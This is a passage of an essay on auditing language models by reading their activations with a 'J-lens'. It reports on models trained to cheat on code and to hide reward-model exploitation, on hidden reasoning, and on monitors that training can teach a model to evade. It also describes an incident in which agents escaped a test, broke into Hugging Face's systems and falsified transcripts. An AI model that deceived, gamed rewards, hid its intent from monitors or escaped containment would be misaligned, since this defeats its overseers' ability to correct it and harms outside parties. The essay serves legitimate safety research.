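Anthropic's researchers also examined two models that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave. One was trained to cheat on coding tasks, first with synthetic documents describing ways to cheat and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its replies begin with "I", and counted words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the top ten of the readout. These words were common in the trained model's readouts and almost absent from those of an unaltered model. They were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so they may partly reflect the documents' content.

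The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to hide this. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's readouts on many kinds of prompts, including arithmetic questions, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden objective.

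The readout distinguishes these models from their normal counterparts well, but it reveals much less about any one answer. For example, a hidden preference for chocolate presumably doesn't affect how the model multiplies 17 by 23. The missing test is to remove "reward" and "bias" while the model writes a banana bread recipe and see whether it still adds chocolate.

The same researchers did run a test of that kind on good behaviour that they had trained into Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, it had to answer users after receiving hidden instructions to mislead them. The table gives its dishonesty scores, from 0 to 1, with and without the directions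 for ethical words that had become more active during training:

| | Before training | After training | Before, words removed | After, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training lowered the scores on the two tests by 0.18 and 0.33 with the words intact, but by only 0.03 and 0.25 with the words removed. About five sixths of the improvement on the first test therefore depended on those words, compared with about a quarter on the second. The comparison with the untrained model matters because removing the words also raised that model's score on the second test, by 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the trained model.

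### Reasoning over rows of dots

A model can sometimes use extra tokens to compute even when those tokens contain no information. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They put filler such as dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gains on the atomic-number questions were smaller. A later reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, also improved when it wrote the filler itself.

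They tried to recover the intermediate values without training a probe or giving their method the right answers:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score across questions, so that tokens with high scores everywhere drop out.
3. Add up the scores and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Ask another language model what the first model was working out, without showing it the question or the answer.

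On questions the models answered correctly, the best of these judges recovered the intermediate values 82–94% of the time, depending on the task and model. The top two tokens alone contained them 35–85% of the time. When Brauer and colleagues kept only the numbers in DeepSeek's lists for sums of two facts, the judge's success fell from 82% to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two intermediate numbers with random ones, its success fell to 39%. The judge therefore relied on both the right numbers and words, such as the names of elements, that helped it choose between them.

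They also tested whether the answer depended on the activations at the filler. A transformer stores vectors for earlier positions in its KV cache, which attention reads at later positions. The researchers took pairs of questions in which the model had to add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied the stored vectors for 100 filler dots from the first question's run into the second's. The answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place among the second run's possible outputs, and the model gave it as its output 13% of the time.

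A more selective version used sums of two facts, with 50 dots as filler. Copying all the filler moved the other run's answer up by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where one of the facts was most readable moved it up by 65, while copying the other 41 moved it up by 12. This is good evidence that the readout found information the model used.

The answer rarely changed completely, even though the intermediate values were usually readable. The models could still use the original question, and perhaps partial results stored outside the filler. The conditions were also favourable for finding the intermediate values, since each had a simple name and nobody had trained the models to hide them.

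### The Hidden CoT Detection Score

The Hidden CoT Detection Score ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) measures whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning, without identifying the steps. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a model each question with three different prompts: one requesting step-by-step reasoning, one requesting only the answer, and a neutral one requesting neither.

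They described each response by six measurements:

- time per output token
- average uncertainty about the next token
- how that uncertainty changed during the response
- how often the answer stayed the same when they paraphrased the question
- how much accuracy fell when they added an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog
- how much accuracy fell when they suppressed the activations that seemed most influential, compared with others from similar positions

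After putting these on a common scale, they calculated

score = D(neutral, direct) − D(neutral, step-by-step),

where D is the distance between two sets of measurements. If the distances are 4 and 2.5, the score is +1.5, which means that the neutral response is more like step-by-step reasoning than like a direct answer.

On 50 school mathematics problems, the average score, adjusted for response length, was +1.41 for Qwen3-4B Instruct and +1.87 for Qwen3-4B Thinking, a version trained to reason at length. The unadjusted score was often high even for one-step sums and simple facts, but after adjustment, seven of eight such control tests gave no significantly positive result.

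The score also depends on how researchers set up the three conditions. In an earlier conference abstract, Singh and colleagues reported scores of only +0.33 to +0.60 for the Thinking model, which kept reasoning when they told it not to. For the later version, they forced the model's reasoning block closed in both the direct and neutral conditions.

The main difficulty is that the reasoning may not be hidden at all. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the Instruct model's neutral responses had a median length of 254 tokens, compared with 6 for its direct answers, so it was probably writing out its reasoning. If it did the same on the mathematics problems, a positive score there would be unsurprising. The only measurement that involved changing activations was of little help, since 33 of its 70 nonzero results were positive and 37 were negative. Singh and colleagues describe the score as consistent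 with hidden reasoning but not proof of it.

### Missed steps and false alarms

An audit that starts from a list of words can miss a reasoning step if the right word isn't on the list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict when a model built for studying unspoken test recognition would produce a particular marker. With Anthropic's readout, the median AUC across four sets of prompts was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A larger word list raised the median to 0.717, but predictions on one of the four sets were still little better than guessing.

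Researchers can also choose the words from data. To detect misleading chains of thought, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) divides each text into five phases and searches a fixed dictionary for the most informative words at each layer and phase. It fixes the list before the final evaluation, for the same reason the essay auditor wrote hers in advance. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, a method that could turn up candidates no one had thought of.

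Reasoning steps that can't be expressed in a single word can be hard to identify from J-lens readouts. Anthropic's researchers gave an automated auditor these readouts and asked it to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an auditor given autoencoder descriptions. On a fifth, it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the auditor with descriptions scored 10. One claim about that transcript was that the model had recognised that its answer achieved a hidden goal. The readout contained "reward", but the auditor couldn't establish the more specific claim from that word. The descriptions had an advantage because the ground truth came from an earlier study that used the same kind of descriptions.

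Backup copies can hide a step that the auditor has named correctly, and a well-practised behaviour may not use J-space at all. A negative result is therefore more convincing if the same method finds the step in a case where it should be present. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) makes such a comparison by counting words related to falsity in J-lens readouts while a model repeats false statements. These words were common in the original model, but in a model trained to accept statements placed in a special tag, they were about as rare for false statements as for true ones. This is some evidence that the second model didn't internally represent the statements as false, though it might have done so in a way the word counts missed.

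False alarms mostly come from information that is present but unused, like "reward" during a multiplication, but interventions can also produce them. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tried to correct false answers from the language model Minerva-7B by erasing a direction associated with the falsehood. Its automatic check sometimes counted an answer as corrected when it had been right all along, was still false, or had got worse. The study had only 25 test prompts, and the erasure made the response worse in 3 of them. An essay auditor should therefore read the edited outputs herself to check that the model is still marking the essay.

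### Access and cost

These tests require a working copy of the model. Saved activations would let an outsider read candidate steps, but not patch them and observe the effect. Brauer and colleagues note that they couldn't verify their method on closed models such as Claude or GPT. A developer could run patches for an outside auditor without sharing the weights, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to run them correctly.

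AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats investigating incidents as part of oversight. Access to the model can be especially limited at that stage. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Without the model, investigators couldn't test whether any unwritten step had affected what the agents did.

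When the model is available, reading its activations with the J-lens takes little compute. It needs one matrix multiplication per layer, and researchers compute each matrix only once. Testing takes much more compute. The essay audit needs 23 runs: two unedited, two for each of the ten concepts, and one for the clamp. That is practical for a single mark, but a school with 1,000 essays would need about 23,000 runs. When the outcome is rare and depends on random sampling, even one question can require hundreds of long runs, such as the 360 in the blackmail experiment.

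### Training against the readout

If a developer trained a model until "fake" and "secretly" no longer appeared in its readouts, the model might stop planning to deceive, or it might represent the same plan in a form that the lens doesn't capture. The readout would look the same in both cases. Researchers have already seen a similar problem with written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and others in which strong training against a chain-of-thought monitor could lead a model to keep cheating while hiding its intent.

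Training could also change the readout by accident. Haiku's reflection training involved only text, yet it made ethical words more active in the model's readouts. In the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, later safety training reduced the deception-related words, but the model still misbehaved on some agentic coding tasks. So a weaker signal after training doesn't guarantee that the problem is gone.

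The safest precaution is to keep the readout, and anything chosen with its help, out of training. Auditors can also use a second readout method that the developer hasn't trained against. The first step of the essay audit doesn't depend on any readout. Even if training had removed every trace of "Darwin" from the J-lens, auditors could still change the clue and see that the clue had raised the mark.

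### Leads or proof

Mediation tests are easiest to justify as a way to generate leads. A lead only has to direct attention better than chance, and a false one means some extra checking. Anthropic's researchers recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts for review, but say they aren't comfortable claiming it is sufficient for monitoring. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* likewise concludes that the lens is more useful for reading a model than for intervening on it. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, which is a greater danger when someone treats a readout as conclusive.

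The argument for treating the results as proof is that an intervention directly tests the answer in dispute. The auditor can rerun the model on the same essay, change one thing and measure the result, and anyone with the same access can repeat the test. If removing the "Darwin" concept from the activations lowers the mark by 1.8 points, while removing control concepts does almost nothing, the test shows that the mark for that essay depends on that part of the activations. To call that part "the inference that Darwin wrote this", the auditor would also need to run tests with new clues and other writers.

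With that evidence, a positive result would justify re-marking the essay, and I think it would be strong enough to use against a developer who denied that the author's identity had mattered. A negative result couldn't establish that the marking was fair, because the auditor may have missed a step. To test fairness, the school would do better to vary the clues about authorship in many essays and check whether the marks change.
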